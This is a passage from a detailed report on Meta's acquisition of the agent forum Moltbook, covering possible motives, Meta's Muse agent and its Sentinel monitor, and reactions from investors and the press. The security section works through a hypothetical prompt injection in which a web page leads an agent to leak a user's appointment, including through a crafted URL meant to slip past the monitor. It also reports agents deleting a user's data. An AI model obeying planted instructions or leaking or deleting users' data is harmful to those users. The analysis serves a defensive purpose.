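Now compare this with an ordinary advert. If the shop pays $1 for each click and one click in 20 leads to a sale, each sale costs it $20 in advertising. A registry operator that took 5% of Maya's $80 would earn $4. To earn as much as the adverts did, it would have to take 25%, and the shop would then have a strong reason to look for another registry. (These prices are made up, but the comparison would look similar with any realistic ones.)

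Selling a higher place on the list might not bring in much money either. A top position is valuable today because people get tired of scrolling. Maya's agent can contact 40 shops almost as easily as three, so it has less reason to care about their order. The registry operator could show her agent only the shops that had paid, but then Maya would get a worse deal and might switch to an agent that searched elsewhere.

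Running the registry is therefore worth most to a company that also provides the agents on both sides, and Meta was well placed to do that. On the January call, Zuckerberg promised "agentic shopping tools" that would help people find products from the businesses in Meta's catalogue. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said people in Mexico and the Philippines were already having more than a million conversations a week with its business agents. According to Dolphin Research's summary of the April call, held after the purchase, Meta expected personal and business agents to form an ecosystem.

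This is good evidence that Meta cared about commerce between agents, but weaker evidence that it bought Moltbook for that reason, because the plans were public on the day the site launched. Meta had also been working on bargaining software for years. Fortune (2026) describes a 2017 Facebook experiment in which negotiating bots drifted into a private language, which led to alarmed headlines much like those about Moltbook. The researchers adjusted the set-up because they wanted bots that could bargain with people.

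Moltbook had few of the features that Maya's purchase would need. It had no good way to search for a knitwear shop, and its agents rarely replied to one another, as they would have to in a negotiation. Competitors were further along with payments. Storyboard18 reported in January that Google and OpenAI already had platforms for purchases by agents, with partners including Stripe and Uber.

It also wasn't clear that people wanted this. Entrepreneur India's *Meta’s Moltbook Deal and Intensified Focus on Agentic AI For Ecommerce* cites a forecast by the consultancy Bain that agents could handle $300 billion to $500 billion of US shopping by 2030. But it also mentions a report that OpenAI had scaled back Instant Checkout, its in-app purchase feature, and was sending shoppers to other companies' apps to pay. Mike Krieger of Anthropic said at the February conference that most people weren't ready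 to give AI full control of their computers. Meta seems to have become fairly cautious too. According to AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings*, a summary of the company's call on the third quarter of 2026, Meta expected adoption to be uneven, with people still involved in much of the near-term use.

The commerce explanation is strongest when combined with the founders' experience. Schlicht and Parr had sold shopping bots to online stores and then got large numbers of agents onto one network. Few other people had done both, and Meta needed both kinds of experience for its plans.

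### Publicity, or a cheap way to remove a rival

Perez's last suggestion was that the deal kept MSL in the news. Moltbook was good at attracting attention. According to a TechCrunch passage that Reece quotes, Moltbook "broke containment", reaching people who had never heard of OpenClaw and who reacted strongly to the idea of AI agents talking about them.

Publicity was more likely a welcome extra than the purpose of the deal. A company buying publicity would normally promote what it had bought, but Meta's short statement didn't mention the forum. The attention was also partly negative, since any article about Moltbook was likely to bring up the exposed database and the faked posts.

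People naturally suspect that Meta bought Moltbook to keep it from becoming a rival, because Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, when both were small companies growing fast. Schlicht's plans did overlap with Meta's business. Besides his identity service for agents, he imagined a world where every person had a bot and famous people's bots became famous themselves. TBPN Digest also mentions a post by Brian Kim of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who thought Moltbook had solved the "cold start" problem, which is that few people join a new social network because it is dull until enough others have joined. Agents don't get bored, so they can keep posting until an audience arrives.

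By March, Moltbook looked like a small threat to Meta, because posting had dropped and most agents had become inactive. Meta also hired the founders into its main AI division and described the registry to employees as an achievement, neither of which it needed to do to remove a rival.

Still, Meta may have bought Moltbook as cheap insurance against the chance that a funded Moltbook, or a competitor that bought it, would end up running the main list of agents. That could have made sense even if Meta thought Moltbook was unlikely to succeed. This is a guess, since none of the coverage names another bidder.

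### What Meta could not have built itself

Meta could have rebuilt the forum and a basic registry in days. It didn't need to buy the public posts either, because researchers were downloading them for free. The private messages and internal logs weren't available that way, but nothing suggests that Meta wanted them.

The agents already on the site were harder to copy. Their owners had told them to keep coming back, and many owners had chosen OpenClaw because it was open source and ran on their own computers. They might not have signed up for a forum that carried Meta's name from the start. But the site had only a few thousand active agents, and Meta could offer an agent to any of the billions of people who use its apps.

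That leaves the name and the two founders. Meta already had plenty of well-known names. The founders had just run the largest public experiment with privately owned agents, experience Meta couldn't have built up in a few weeks, and they might otherwise have taken investors' money or gone to a competitor. This is the main reason to put the founders first among the explanations.

### Telling the explanations apart

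Most of these explanations could be true at once. Meta could have lost Steinberger, looked for other people who knew the OpenClaw world, and chosen Schlicht and Parr because their registry and shopping bots were close to what it wanted to build. In that case, Shah's message would have been sincere even if Meta never meant to use Moltbook's code or accounts. The idea that Meta wanted to remove a rival is harder to reconcile with the registry explanation, because a company that only wants a rival gone has no reason to develop its product.

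The date when talks began would make OpenAI's role much clearer, but neither company has published it. If Meta first contacted Schlicht in early February, while it was still courting Steinberger, it wasn't looking for a consolation prize. Gizmodo's account becomes much more convincing if Meta first called in the days after 15 February.

The split of the money would also help show what Meta wanted. A low price for the site and large awards to the founders for staying at Meta would suggest that it mainly wanted them, while a high price for the site would suggest that it valued the registry or feared that someone else would get it.

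The founders' jobs are another clue. Work on Meta's business agents would support the commerce explanation, and work on identity for agents would support Shah's. Meta wanted the registry if it moved Moltbook's list of agents into its own products, and mostly wanted Schlicht and Parr if it left the site alone and built its agents without it.

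## Where did Moltbook fit among Meta's agent deals and products?

Moltbook was a small purchase in Meta's much larger effort to build agents for people and businesses. Six months later Meta launched a personal agent called Muse, which has far more in common with OpenClaw than with Moltbook. Meta is also working on rules that would let a shopper's agent deal directly with a shop's agent. These rules are the closest thing to Moltbook in Meta's plans, but there is no direct evidence that Moltbook influenced them.

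### The lab and the Manus deal

Meta set up MSL in the middle of 2025. Siegler (2025) writes that the company had to overhaul its approach to AI that year after embarrassing itself. Meta spent nearly $15 billion on 49% of the data company Scale AI, whose CEO, Alexandr Wang, became head of the new lab. Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg wanted an "elite, talent-dense team" to develop Meta's next models.

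The lab needed a good model before it could offer a good agent, because an agent takes many steps in a row and its mistakes add up. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Zuckerberg explained on Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that until MSL had a strong model of its own, Meta built prototypes with its older models or other companies' models.

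In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Singapore company with Chinese founders whose agent did research and other tasks for paying users. Siegler quotes the Wall Street Journal, which reported a price of more than $2 billion, and a Nikkei Asia source who put it between $2 billion and $3 billion. Manus apparently had well over $100 million a year in recurring revenue. Meta said it would keep selling the service and build it into its own apps.

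Manus would have given Meta a working agent and an AI business immediately. Its chief executive was to report to Meta's chief operating officer, not to Wang, which Siegler took as a sign that Meta wanted the business as much as the technology. But Manus ran on models from companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba, so it didn't solve Meta's lack of a strong model.

The Manus deal doesn't seem to have gone smoothly. Meta had said that Manus would end its Chinese ownership and its operations in China. When an analyst asked about the deal on 29 April, four months after the agreement, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said "we're still working through the details" and had no update. Neither she nor Zuckerberg brought up Manus on the July call.

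Meta bought Moltbook after the Manus agreement and before that answer. Manus had paying customers and a product that did useful work, while Meta mainly gained the founders' experience from Moltbook.

### Moltbook next to Meta's spending

Meta's capital spending, which goes mostly on data centres, servers and networks, was $72.2 billion in 2025. Meta first planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026, then raised the range to $125 billion to $145 billion in April. By October it expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion.

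Meta paid at most $372 million in cash for Moltbook in the first quarter, about one day of its planned capital spending for 2026. The $2 billion price of Manus would equal five or six days. In April, Meta raised both ends of its capital spending forecast by $10 billion, mainly because components had become more expensive. That increase was 27 times the most it could have paid for Moltbook in the first quarter.

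Meta counts acquisitions separately from capital spending, so this comparison only gives a sense of scale. It is also a poor measure of how useful the purchase was, since a good product idea can cost far less than a data centre. But the difference in scale does mean Meta could buy Moltbook without being very confident in it.

### Muse Spark and the business agents

MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. (Muse is the name of both a family of models and the personal agent.) Meta put Muse Spark into Meta AI, the assistant in its apps. Zuckerberg said the model had "unlocked" the product team, which could now build on a strong model of Meta's own. Muse Spark 1.1 followed in the summer. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said this version was particularly good at using computers and other tools, the main skills an agent needs.

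Meta Business Agent was already in use by then. It answers customers' questions, recommends products and completes sales for businesses on Meta's messaging apps. Meta's business agents handled one million conversations a week at the start of 2026. By late April they handled more than ten million, after Meta extended them to small businesses in Latin America and Indonesia on WhatsApp, and to the Asia-Pacific region on Messenger. By late July they were available worldwide on both apps, and more than a million businesses were using them every week. The July figure is for businesses, not conversations, so it doesn't show how much use had grown since April.

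Li's main example was Movida, a Brazilian car rental company with nearly 400 locations. Its agent takes a customer through the whole booking on WhatsApp, from choosing a car to paying, and a returning customer can finish in as few as three messages. Over one month, Movida's daily bookings through WhatsApp were 44% higher than a year earlier, and the agent handled 85% of conversations without human help. The 85% figure is better evidence that the agent works, because the rise in bookings might partly reflect more people using WhatsApp to rent cars, or Movida growing in general.

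In April the service was free for most businesses. By July Meta was charging through a mix of subscriptions and volume-based fees. Zuckerberg expected businesses to increasingly pay only when the agent got results, much as they do with Meta's adverts.

Schlicht and Parr would fit in well with Meta's business agents, because they used to sell shopping bots for Messenger. But they can't take much credit for the agents' early growth. Before Moltbook launched, the agents were already handling a million conversations a week, and they reached ten million a week only six weeks after the founders were due to start. These agents also mostly talk to people, whereas Moltbook's were supposed to talk to each other.

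### What Meta told investors about agents meeting agents

In January, Zuckerberg was mainly interested in the information an agent has about its user. TechCrunch's *Zuckerberg teases agentic commerce tools and major AI rollout in 2026* quotes him as saying that much of an agent's value comes from "the unique context that they can see". This argument suits Meta well because it already knows a lot about people's interests and relationships.

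On the April call he described two kinds of agent, one to help people with their personal goals and one to help businesses find and serve customers. Li added that Meta wanted to let the two kinds "interact with each other" and hoped they would form "a thriving commerce ecosystem on our platform". She said some of this was "a little bit further out" and that Meta could eventually earn commissions or sell a premium version.

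An analyst then asked how new consumer apps were changing Meta's plans for agents. He named OpenClaw, an app called Poke, and Dreamer, which he said Meta had recently acquired. Neither he nor Zuckerberg mentioned Moltbook, although Meta had confirmed that purchase seven weeks earlier. Zuckerberg called OpenClaw "a very exciting glimpse" of what should be possible, but found it too rough for most people because they had to install it on a computer and type commands into a terminal. He guessed that a few million people at most could manage that, and Meta wanted to reach billions.

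He also said there were few agents he would want to give to his mother. Peter Steinberger had set himself almost the same standard when he joined OpenAI.

In July, Zuckerberg said that people would soon deal with several agents and that WhatsApp would become more important as the place to do so. He was still mostly describing people messaging agents.

Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that Meta said on the October call that it was working with partners including Shopify and Walmart on the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard that would define how a consumer's agent can deal securely with a business's agent. Sunny K S, in *Meta's Muse AI*, quotes Zuckerberg as saying that buying something would mean "talking to their agent", not just visiting a company's website.

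Without such a standard, the agent looking for Maya's green wool jumper has to use a shop's website much as she would. It opens and reads pages, picks a size and fills in the order form, and it may get stuck if the shop redesigns the page. Under the protocol, her agent would presumably send a request straight to the shop's agent and receive a structured answer with the price, available sizes and delivery date. According to AlphaSense, Meta expects a gradual move towards "permissioned" arrangements like this, in which the business has agreed to give the agent access.

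Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale. Zuckerberg said that Meta earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its apps and that he expects Muse to bring in even more. If Meta charged 5%, which is only a guess, it would make $10 on a $200 purchase, so one person would have to make 30 such purchases a year to bring in $300 in fees. Subscriptions or higher fees would help, but businesses already worry about losing direct contact with their customers and could refuse to pay much.

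He also wants Muse to make money sooner than Meta's products usually do, because it is expensive to run. Meta normally waits until a product has a huge audience before trying to make money from it. In the third quarter, Meta spent $2.1 billion more than the cash its business brought in, although Muse was only a small part of the reason.

### Muse, the consumer version of OpenClaw

Meta's internal name for Muse during development was Hatch. The Information reported in May that Meta was building a consumer version of OpenClaw under that name, and in August that it would launch within weeks. In an interview for Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, Zuckerberg says he had OpenClaw coach him in mixed martial arts before Muse worked. Cameras in his gym filmed him, and the agent picked out still images and gave him advice between rounds. He later tested Muse on the same task.

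Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September. Users text it in its own app or on WhatsApp, and it can send emails, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate. It keeps working after the user closes the app and contacts them when something changes or it needs permission. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that basic use is free and that people who want more can pay $20 or $100 a month.

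OpenClaw does much the same things, but its owner usually has to set it up and keep a computer running. Meta's *Introducing Muse* explains that each Muse has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on Meta's servers and behaves like a separate one. The virtual machine contains the agent, a browser and the user's data, and Meta says no one else's agent can reach it.

A second agent, called Sentinel, runs on the same machine but separately from Muse. When Muse wants to send anything to the internet, Sentinel can allow it, block it or ask the user. For example, if Muse finds a cheap flight, it can fill in the booking form but needs the user's approval before paying. A record shows everything Muse has done and what it plans to do.

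Users decide which services to connect and what Muse may do with each one. For example, they can let it read their email but not send any, or limit permission to one task or a fixed period. Meta's executives told Axios that too many requests would lead people to approve them without reading. Muse therefore asks about sensitive actions and goes ahead with less risky ones that the user has already authorised, though it is hard to decide which actions belong in each group.

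Muse can use passwords without seeing them. For payments, it can use Link, a service from the payment company Stripe that creates a single-use card number. A dishonest shop couldn't charge that number again, and Muse never sees the user's real card details.

Meta says it doesn't share Muse conversations with its advertising systems. It can use the conversations to train its models unless the user opts out. It has promised a version for later in 2026 that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds, so that "not even Meta can access it". That implies Meta can access the ordinary version, at least in principle.

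By the October call, more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse, and about a quarter used it on a given day. Shopping was a leading use, and the average purchase was over $200. Stripe had to raise its credit limits in the first week because people were spending more than expected. These figures come from Meta, and the product is new and heavily promoted, so it is too early to know how many people will keep using it.

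Human contractors placed some of the phone calls that users made through Muse, and Meta employees raised privacy concerns, according to internal posts described in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026). A contractor who calls a clinic for a user presumably has to know who the user is and what they want, and a separate virtual machine doesn't keep that information from the contractor. The arrangement also resembles Moltbook, where nobody could tell whether an agent or a person had written a post.

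### Isolation compared with an open forum

Moltbook and Muse take nearly opposite approaches to other people's agents.

| | OpenClaw agent on Moltbook | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Usually on the owner's computer | On its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud |
| Contact with other agents | Reads and answers strangers' agents | No other user's agent can reach its machine |
| Passwords and keys | Can read those the owner gives it | Can use them without seeing them |
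| Outgoing actions | Acts by itself unless the owner has set limits | Sentinel allows, blocks or asks |
| Who can change its routine | The owner, and Moltbook through its checklist | The user, and Meta, which runs the service |

The isolation stops other agents from breaking into a user's machine, but it doesn't keep out everything they write. Muse opens web pages and reads email, and either can contain a prompt injection. Suppose Anna, whose OpenClaw agent gave away her dentist's appointment on Moltbook, now uses Muse. It opens a page about scheduling where somebody has written that every agent should email its owner's next appointment to a certain address. Muse might still take this for an instruction and write the email, but it has to check with Anna before sending it, and she can refuse.

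A cleverer attacker could avoid email by having the page tell Muse to open a web address containing "dentist-tuesday-3pm". The owner of that site would then find the appointment in the list of addresses visitors had requested. To Anna, this would look like ordinary browsing. Sentinel must approve every outgoing request, but it would have to recognize that the address contains private information. Meta calls Sentinel an agent, so it presumably runs on a language model too and will sometimes get this wrong.

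Muse therefore still has all three abilities in Willison's dangerous combination, but Meta has added a safeguard to the last one, sending information out. This is much better protection than a typical OpenClaw agent had on Moltbook, but removing one of the abilities would be safer.

Agents can cause harm without an attacker. Summer Yue, a director working on AI safety at Meta, wrote on X that an OpenClaw agent had deleted some of her data after she gave it access to her email. Axios cites her case as an example of the risks that Muse has to avoid. Keeping other agents away would not have helped her, because her own agent deleted the data, but Muse's permissions might have. If she had let Muse only read her email, it couldn't have deleted any, and it couldn't have reached files on her computer unless she had connected them. If she had given it full control of her inbox, the outcome would have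 depended largely on whether Muse treated deletion as a sensitive action. Meta's examples of sensitive actions are sending an email and making a purchase.

Muse also gives Meta much more control over agents than Moltbook did. Moltbook's checklist reached only a few thousand active agents, and their owners could disconnect them. More than ten million people have set up a Muse, and Meta runs the software, the model and the machine for each one. Users have to trust Meta not to misuse that control.

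The Personal Agent Protocol will test the isolation. Muse can contact a shop's agent without letting it into the virtual machine, so Meta's promise could still hold. But the shop's replies are text from an outsider, and they might include a claim that Muse's user would surely want the extended warranty. Knowing that the message came from Walmart would help if something went wrong, but it wouldn't stop Muse from acting on such a claim too readily.

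### Later purchases

Meta continued to buy small AI companies after Muse came out. It reportedly bought Stilla in September, and in November it bought Conductor, whose app lets a software engineer run several coding agents at once. Each agent works in its own copy of the project, so the agents don't overwrite one another's changes. *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel* (Dina, 2026) reports that the team joined MSL and that Meta didn't disclose the price.

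The terms look a lot like Moltbook's. In both cases Meta hired the team into MSL, did not disclose the price and let existing users stay for a while. Conductor said more about what would happen next. It stopped accepting new users immediately, said its online service would close on 20 November and promised updates to its desktop app until early 2027. Its chief executive also said the team would work with Wang and Nat Friedman at MSL and would have "something new" for users early in the new year.

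Conductor also gave Meta something it could use immediately. Meta had launched its own coding agent, Muse Code, in August, and Conductor's team had spent more than a year building tools for people who manage several such agents. Moltbook had no obvious place among Meta's products in March, when Meta had not yet released Muse Spark or Muse.

### Signs of Moltbook in Meta's products

Meta's launch post for Muse doesn't mention Moltbook or its founders, Schlicht and Parr, and nobody brought them up on the April or July earnings calls. This is only weak evidence that the founders had no part in Muse, because the post doesn't name any Meta employees and two people in a company of about 75,000 would rarely come up on an earnings call. They could have worked on Muse, the business agents, the protocol or something Meta hasn't released.

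A directory would be a clearer sign, since that was the part of Moltbook Meta praised. The launch post describes Muse's features in detail, including its support for the password manager 1Password, but doesn't mention a list in which one person's Muse could find another's. Companies usually advertise features like this, so Muse probably launched without one. Meta must have some internal list of which Muse belongs to which user, but it would need that even if it had never bought Moltbook.

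The protocol is the most likely fit for Moltbook because it covers how agents deal with other agents. It also matches Vishal Shah's praise for Moltbook's registry, since an agent that shops for someone has to prove its identity and find the shop's agent.

The timing also fits, but only loosely. Seven weeks after the Moltbook announcement, Li spoke about personal and business agents interacting, and Meta disclosed the protocol six months after that. But Zuckerberg had promised shopping agents on the day Moltbook launched, and Google had published Agent2Agent nine months before that, so Meta would probably have developed something like the protocol without Moltbook. The protocol's partners also suggest a different starting point. Moltbook brought together hobbyists' agents to talk about anything, while Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on private dealings between a customer and a shop.

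OpenClaw's influence on Meta is easier to see than Moltbook's. Zuckerberg used OpenClaw, discussed it with investors and, according to The Information, had Meta build a consumer version of it. Meta's product is very similar to OpenClaw, although the company failed to hire OpenClaw's creator. Meta has not released anything that resembles Moltbook, whose creators it did hire.

One reason may be that Meta doesn't need a separate registry while it runs the agents on both sides, because both already belong to its own account holders. Once outside companies' agents join in, Meta needs another way to establish who is responsible for each one. A web domain would be enough for a company as large as Walmart. A small shop that runs its own agent, or a person who prefers OpenClaw to Muse, would be harder to check, and experience with Moltbook's registry could still be useful in those cases.

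## How did investors and the press react?

Investors did not visibly react to the Moltbook purchase, which was far too small to move Meta's share price. A cryptocurrency named after the site more than tripled in price, although its holders owned no part of Moltbook. Most reporters described the deal in similar terms but disagreed about whether the site's failings or the race to build AI agents mattered more.

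### Meta's shares

Meta's shares rose 1% on 10 March, the day Axios broke the story, while the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, slipped. In the table, Meta's prices come from Stock Alarm, and the index levels come from WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 3/9/2026* (2026) and *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 3/11/2026* (2026), and the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 3/10/2026* (2026).

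| Date | Meta's close | Change | S&P 500's close | Change | Meta minus index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | $647.39 | +0.4% | 6,795.99 | +0.8% | −0.4 points |
| 10 March | $654.07 | +1.0% | 6,781.48 | −0.2% | +1.2 points |
| 11 March | $654.86 | +0.1% | 6,775.80 | −0.1% | +0.2 points |

Meta's shares beat the index on the day of the news, but Moltbook can hardly have been the reason. Fund Library's *Meta Platforms Inc* lists about 2.52 billion shares, which made the company worth about $1.63 trillion at Monday's closing price. If Meta paid $100 million for Moltbook and investors thought the site and its founders were worth nothing, the share price should have fallen by 0.006%, or four cents. At $372 million, the most Meta could have paid in cash that quarter, the fall would have been 15 cents. The price moved within a range of $11.30 on 10 March.

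Meta's stock beat the index by 1.2 percentage points, a difference worth about $20 billion in market value, and nobody has suggested that Moltbook was worth close to that much.

The timing also suggests that news of the acquisition didn't cause the day's rise in Meta's shares. They opened at $653.56 that Tuesday and closed only 51 cents higher, so nearly all of the gain came before trading began. Bloomberg Law published its report 80 minutes after the opening. Axios published earlier, though, and if its story came out before the market opened, the news could have contributed to the gain.

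Trading in Meta's stock was also ordinary on 10 March. Over the previous 20 trading days, the price had moved up or down by an average of 1.2% a day, and volume had been higher than on 10 March on 18 of those days.

A flat share price would have been just as uninformative about investors' view of the deal. They might have reacted more strongly if they had seen it as a sign of careless spending, but they had much better evidence about Meta's spending. The shares jumped 10.4% on 29 January, the day after Meta's results call, and rose again on 16 March, the day the Moltbook founders were due to start work. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as traders return to AI stocks* (2026) puts the March rise at 2.3% and links it to a report that Meta planned to cut at least a fifth of its workforce, partly to offset the cost of AI.

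### What analysts said

Financial analysts who commented on Meta that week focused on other topics. *What's Going On With Meta Platforms Stock Tuesday?* (Lahiri, 2026), published hours after the news, doesn't mention Moltbook. It attributes Meta's gains to Donald Trump's suggestion that the war with Iran might soon end, which had lifted technology shares. That explains Monday better than Tuesday, when the technology-heavy Nasdaq hardly moved.

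Lahiri also cites the investment firm Citizens, which expected Meta's shares to reach $900 because people were spending 17% more time on its apps than a year earlier. Citizens had repeated that forecast on Monday, probably before anyone outside the deal knew about it.

MEXC's *Meta Platforms (META) Stock Acquires AI Agent Social Network Moltbook* (2026) analyzes Meta as a whole and reports no analyst's opinion of Moltbook. The only analyst it names, Hans Engel of Erste Group, had upgraded Meta from "hold" to "buy" because of its AI investment plans and share price.

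A month earlier, Jared Friedman, a partner at the start-up investor Y Combinator, had written on X that the spam, the scams and the argument over who wrote what made Moltbook "chaotic and messy, just like a real social network".

### The MOLT token

MOLT is a memecoin, a crypto token that people trade because of a joke or a famous name. It appeared on the Base blockchain around the time Moltbook launched and rose more than 1,800% in one day in January. DL News' *What is Moltbook?* reports that Base's official X account posted about the token and that the crypto billionaire Justin Sun appeared to support it when the Huobi exchange listed it.

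DL News couldn't confirm whether Moltbook's team had issued the MOLT token, and pointed out that strangers often launch tokens named after something in the news. In 2021, for example, somebody unconnected to Netflix launched a token called SQUID while the Netflix series Squid Game was popular.

Moltbook denied issuing the MOLT token. In *Meta Acquires AI Agent Platform Moltbook*, Bashir (2026) reports that the team said they "didn't make it" but were "watching it with curiosity", and that the site had no official token. Bashir also mentions a post suggesting that the project was claiming fees from MOLT trades. If so, Moltbook made money from a token it denied issuing, but a single post is weak evidence.

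The MOLT token rose 258% in 24 hours on news of the sale. The table combines Bashir's price with prices from CoinMarketCap's *Moltbook price*, which lists a supply of 100 billion tokens. The price before the news is calculated from the 258% rise.

| Date | Price of one MOLT | Value of all MOLT |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January, the peak | $0.00115 | $115 million |
| Just before news of the sale | $0.000022 | $2.2 million |
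| 11 March | $0.000080 | $8 million |
| About ten months after the peak | $0.0000021 | $0.2 million |

Other figures for the peak range from $93 million in DL News to more than $120 million in Bashir's article. By any of these figures, the token had lost nearly all its value before Meta's purchase became public, and the March jump recovered only a small part of the loss.

The sale gave MOLT holders no claim on Meta's money or on the site. Buyers were presumably betting that the headlines would attract other buyers. Bashir reports that Moltbook and OpenClaw tokens as a group gained 24% that day, so some traders were buying anything with a related name. $100 of MOLT bought at the 11 March price was worth less than $3 by the end of November.

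### Fake posts or the agent race

TechCrunch and The Next Web led with Moltbook's failings. The Next Web listed the AI-written code, the weak security and the staged posts, then remarked, "None of this, it turns out, was disqualifying." These criticisms were well founded, since Wiz had published its findings about the exposed database five weeks earlier.

The Next Web went further than the evidence when it wrote that researchers had confirmed the source of the famous post about a secret language. It said a person had exploited the open database to post as somebody else's agent. But people could stage a post without breaking into anything, and Harlan Stewart traced some of the viral screenshots to marketing accounts.

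The Associated Press, Reuters and MarketWatch gave more weight to the race to build agents. In the story that Fortune carried, the AP wrote that the purchase reflects the industry's "ongoing fascination" with agents, and it mentioned doubts about authenticity and security in the last paragraph. DW also began with the growing interest in agents, then turned to critics who thought people had written many of the posts.

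CNN's *Meta just bought the social network for AI bots* (Gold, 2026) presented the deal as part of a "technological arms race" in which Meta and OpenAI compete for talent and users' attention. The companies were indeed competing for talent, as OpenAI had just hired Peter Steinberger, whom Meta also wanted. Gold also wrote that Moltbook gained "millions of registered bots" within days, but the site's own counter showed only 1.5 million, most of them probably empty accounts.

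Some outlets repeated Moltbook's description of itself. Tech Monitor cites Peter Fedoročko, chief technology officer of the data company GoodData, as saying that agents on the site interact without direct human mediation. Moltbook was supposed to work that way, but the agents' owners could always dictate a post.

Sherwood News was more cautious, writing that the deal might be just an acqui-hire and that it wasn't clear Meta would do anything with Moltbook. Meta has launched nothing resembling the site since, so the caution looks justified.

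### Bubble or shrewd purchase

*Meta's Moltbook gamble looks a lot like bubble behavior* (Morrow, 2026), CNN's other article, was the harshest. Morrow called the purchase a speculative bet on a technology "with no demonstrated utility for humans" and compared the enthusiasm behind it to tulip mania and the dot-com boom. She also cited Meta's spending on the metaverse, a virtual world the company had recently cut back after promoting it for years, as well as its Scale AI deal and the $100 million pay packages it reportedly offered top researchers.

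Morrow was right that Moltbook had shown little practical use, but the conclusion that this pointed to a bubble was a guess. Moltbook is poor evidence of a bubble because a company worth $1.6 trillion can waste $100 million whether or not there is one. Scale AI and the pay offers are more relevant because they involve sums large enough to matter even to Meta.

Morrow doubted that agents were the future of advertising and commerce. Six months later Meta launched Muse, and shopping became one of its leading uses, which makes the wider bet on agents look better than it did in March. This doesn't show that buying Moltbook was a good decision, because nobody has yet shown that Moltbook contributed to Muse or that Muse can pay for itself.

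Noles took the opposite view in eWeek and called the deal a "genius play", though he joked that Facebook had bought an agent network that already had a fake account problem. He saw Moltbook as a glimpse of a time when agents act like users with their own identities instead of running out of sight. He expected swarms of specialised agents to work together across a platform while people occasionally checked on them. He saw a feed like Moltbook's as one version of this and a registry as another, but thought "a network is the bigger prize".

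Noles acknowledged that this forecast might be wrong, and so far it has been only partly right. Muse acts for its user over long periods, as he expected, but Meta isolates it from other users' agents, and it launched with no public profile or feed. Meta's planned protocol for Muse to deal with shops' agents is closer to what he described, although those dealings will be private.

MediaPost described Moltbook as infrastructure that all other agents "must use to communicate" and compared it to the domain name system, the directory that computers use to find websites. This was wrong at the time, because hardly any agents depended on Moltbook and the Agent2Agent protocol already let agents find and contact each other without it.

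### Doubts on Hacker News

On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, the thread *Meta acquires Moltbook* had 485 points after 18 hours. Many commenters didn't understand what Meta had bought.

Commenters' most specific doubts were about the registry. One user looked for the verification technology that Meta's Vishal Shah had praised and found only a login through X. Simon Willison replied that Moltbook also checked an email address, but he wasn't sure this amounted to a registry worth acquiring. Others noted that anyone could pass Moltbook's puzzle for agents by giving it to a language model. These objections hold up well, and anyone could check them against how the site worked.

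A user called neom had built a rival test in which an agent had to write a small app within a time limit, and a panel of language models then judged each of its posts. Faking this would take more work, but a person could still have a model write the app and then dictate the posts. Another commenter suspected that the problem was "essentially unsolvable".

Some criticisms were exaggerated. One user wrote that agents "didn't even write posts on heartbeat", but posting fell by nearly half after Moltbook rewrote the heartbeat checklist, which suggests that at least some agents were following it. Another put crypto spam at about 90% of the site, but Zerhoudi and colleagues' data suggest a lower, though still high, share of about two in five posts.

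Security firms had also made claims that were hard to check. DL News cites one, Codekeeper, as saying that a single bot named OpenClaw created more than 500,000 fake accounts. OpenClaw isn't a particular bot, so this may be a garbled account of the registration test by Wiz's Gal Nagli.

Commenters mostly guessed at Meta's motives. One thought Meta wanted the name, and another suspected that it bought the site to shut it down. A popular theory was that Meta had panicked after OpenAI hired Steinberger. Meta's later purchases of Stilla and Conductor are slight evidence against this theory, since they suggest that Meta regularly bought small AI companies. MediaPost's *Meta Acquires Swedish AI Startup To Boost Automated Business Messaging* (2026) links the Stilla deal to a push to make money from Meta's agents sooner.

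Asked whether Moltbook had any investors, one user replied with what looks like an entry from a company database. It lists an early-stage venture capital deal on 1 March, nine days before the announcement, but doesn't include the amount or the investor's name. If the entry is right, somebody outside the company may have profited from the sale very quickly.

One user in the thread, px43, also defended Moltbook, saying that critics had misunderstood it by expecting agents to act alone. His own agent posted news and research there, collected other agents' responses and told him about anything interesting. He compared it to having a friend who was addicted to social media so that he didn't have to be. His experience may have been unusual, because most comments on Moltbook got no reply.

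## What changed on Moltbook under Meta?

Within a week of the sale announcement, Moltbook had new terms of service that made users solely responsible for whatever their agents did. Little else visibly changed. Activity had been declining since February and kept declining slowly under Meta. By early October, agents were writing roughly 10,000 posts a day.

### The March reset

Business Insider and The Verge reported on the new terms. Digital Today dates Business Insider's report to 16 March. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* (2026) gives the same date for the founders' first day at MSL. AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*, which summarizes The Verge's story, mentions the clause on responsibility and a minimum age of 13.

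*Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* (Shapiro, 2026) reports that Moltbook no longer vouches for the accuracy of what agents post, and that users agree not to rely on those posts in place of their own judgment. It also says that users under 13 need a parent's consent, which contradicts the minimum age. The consent rule probably applies to teenagers.

An X user called Prakash described a much bigger change in a post that Michael Tsai's blog copied on 17 March. Prakash said that Moltbook had cancelled every agent's API key, and that owners had to accept the new terms and privacy rules and pass a human check to get a new one. Prakash also mentioned wider restrictions on content.

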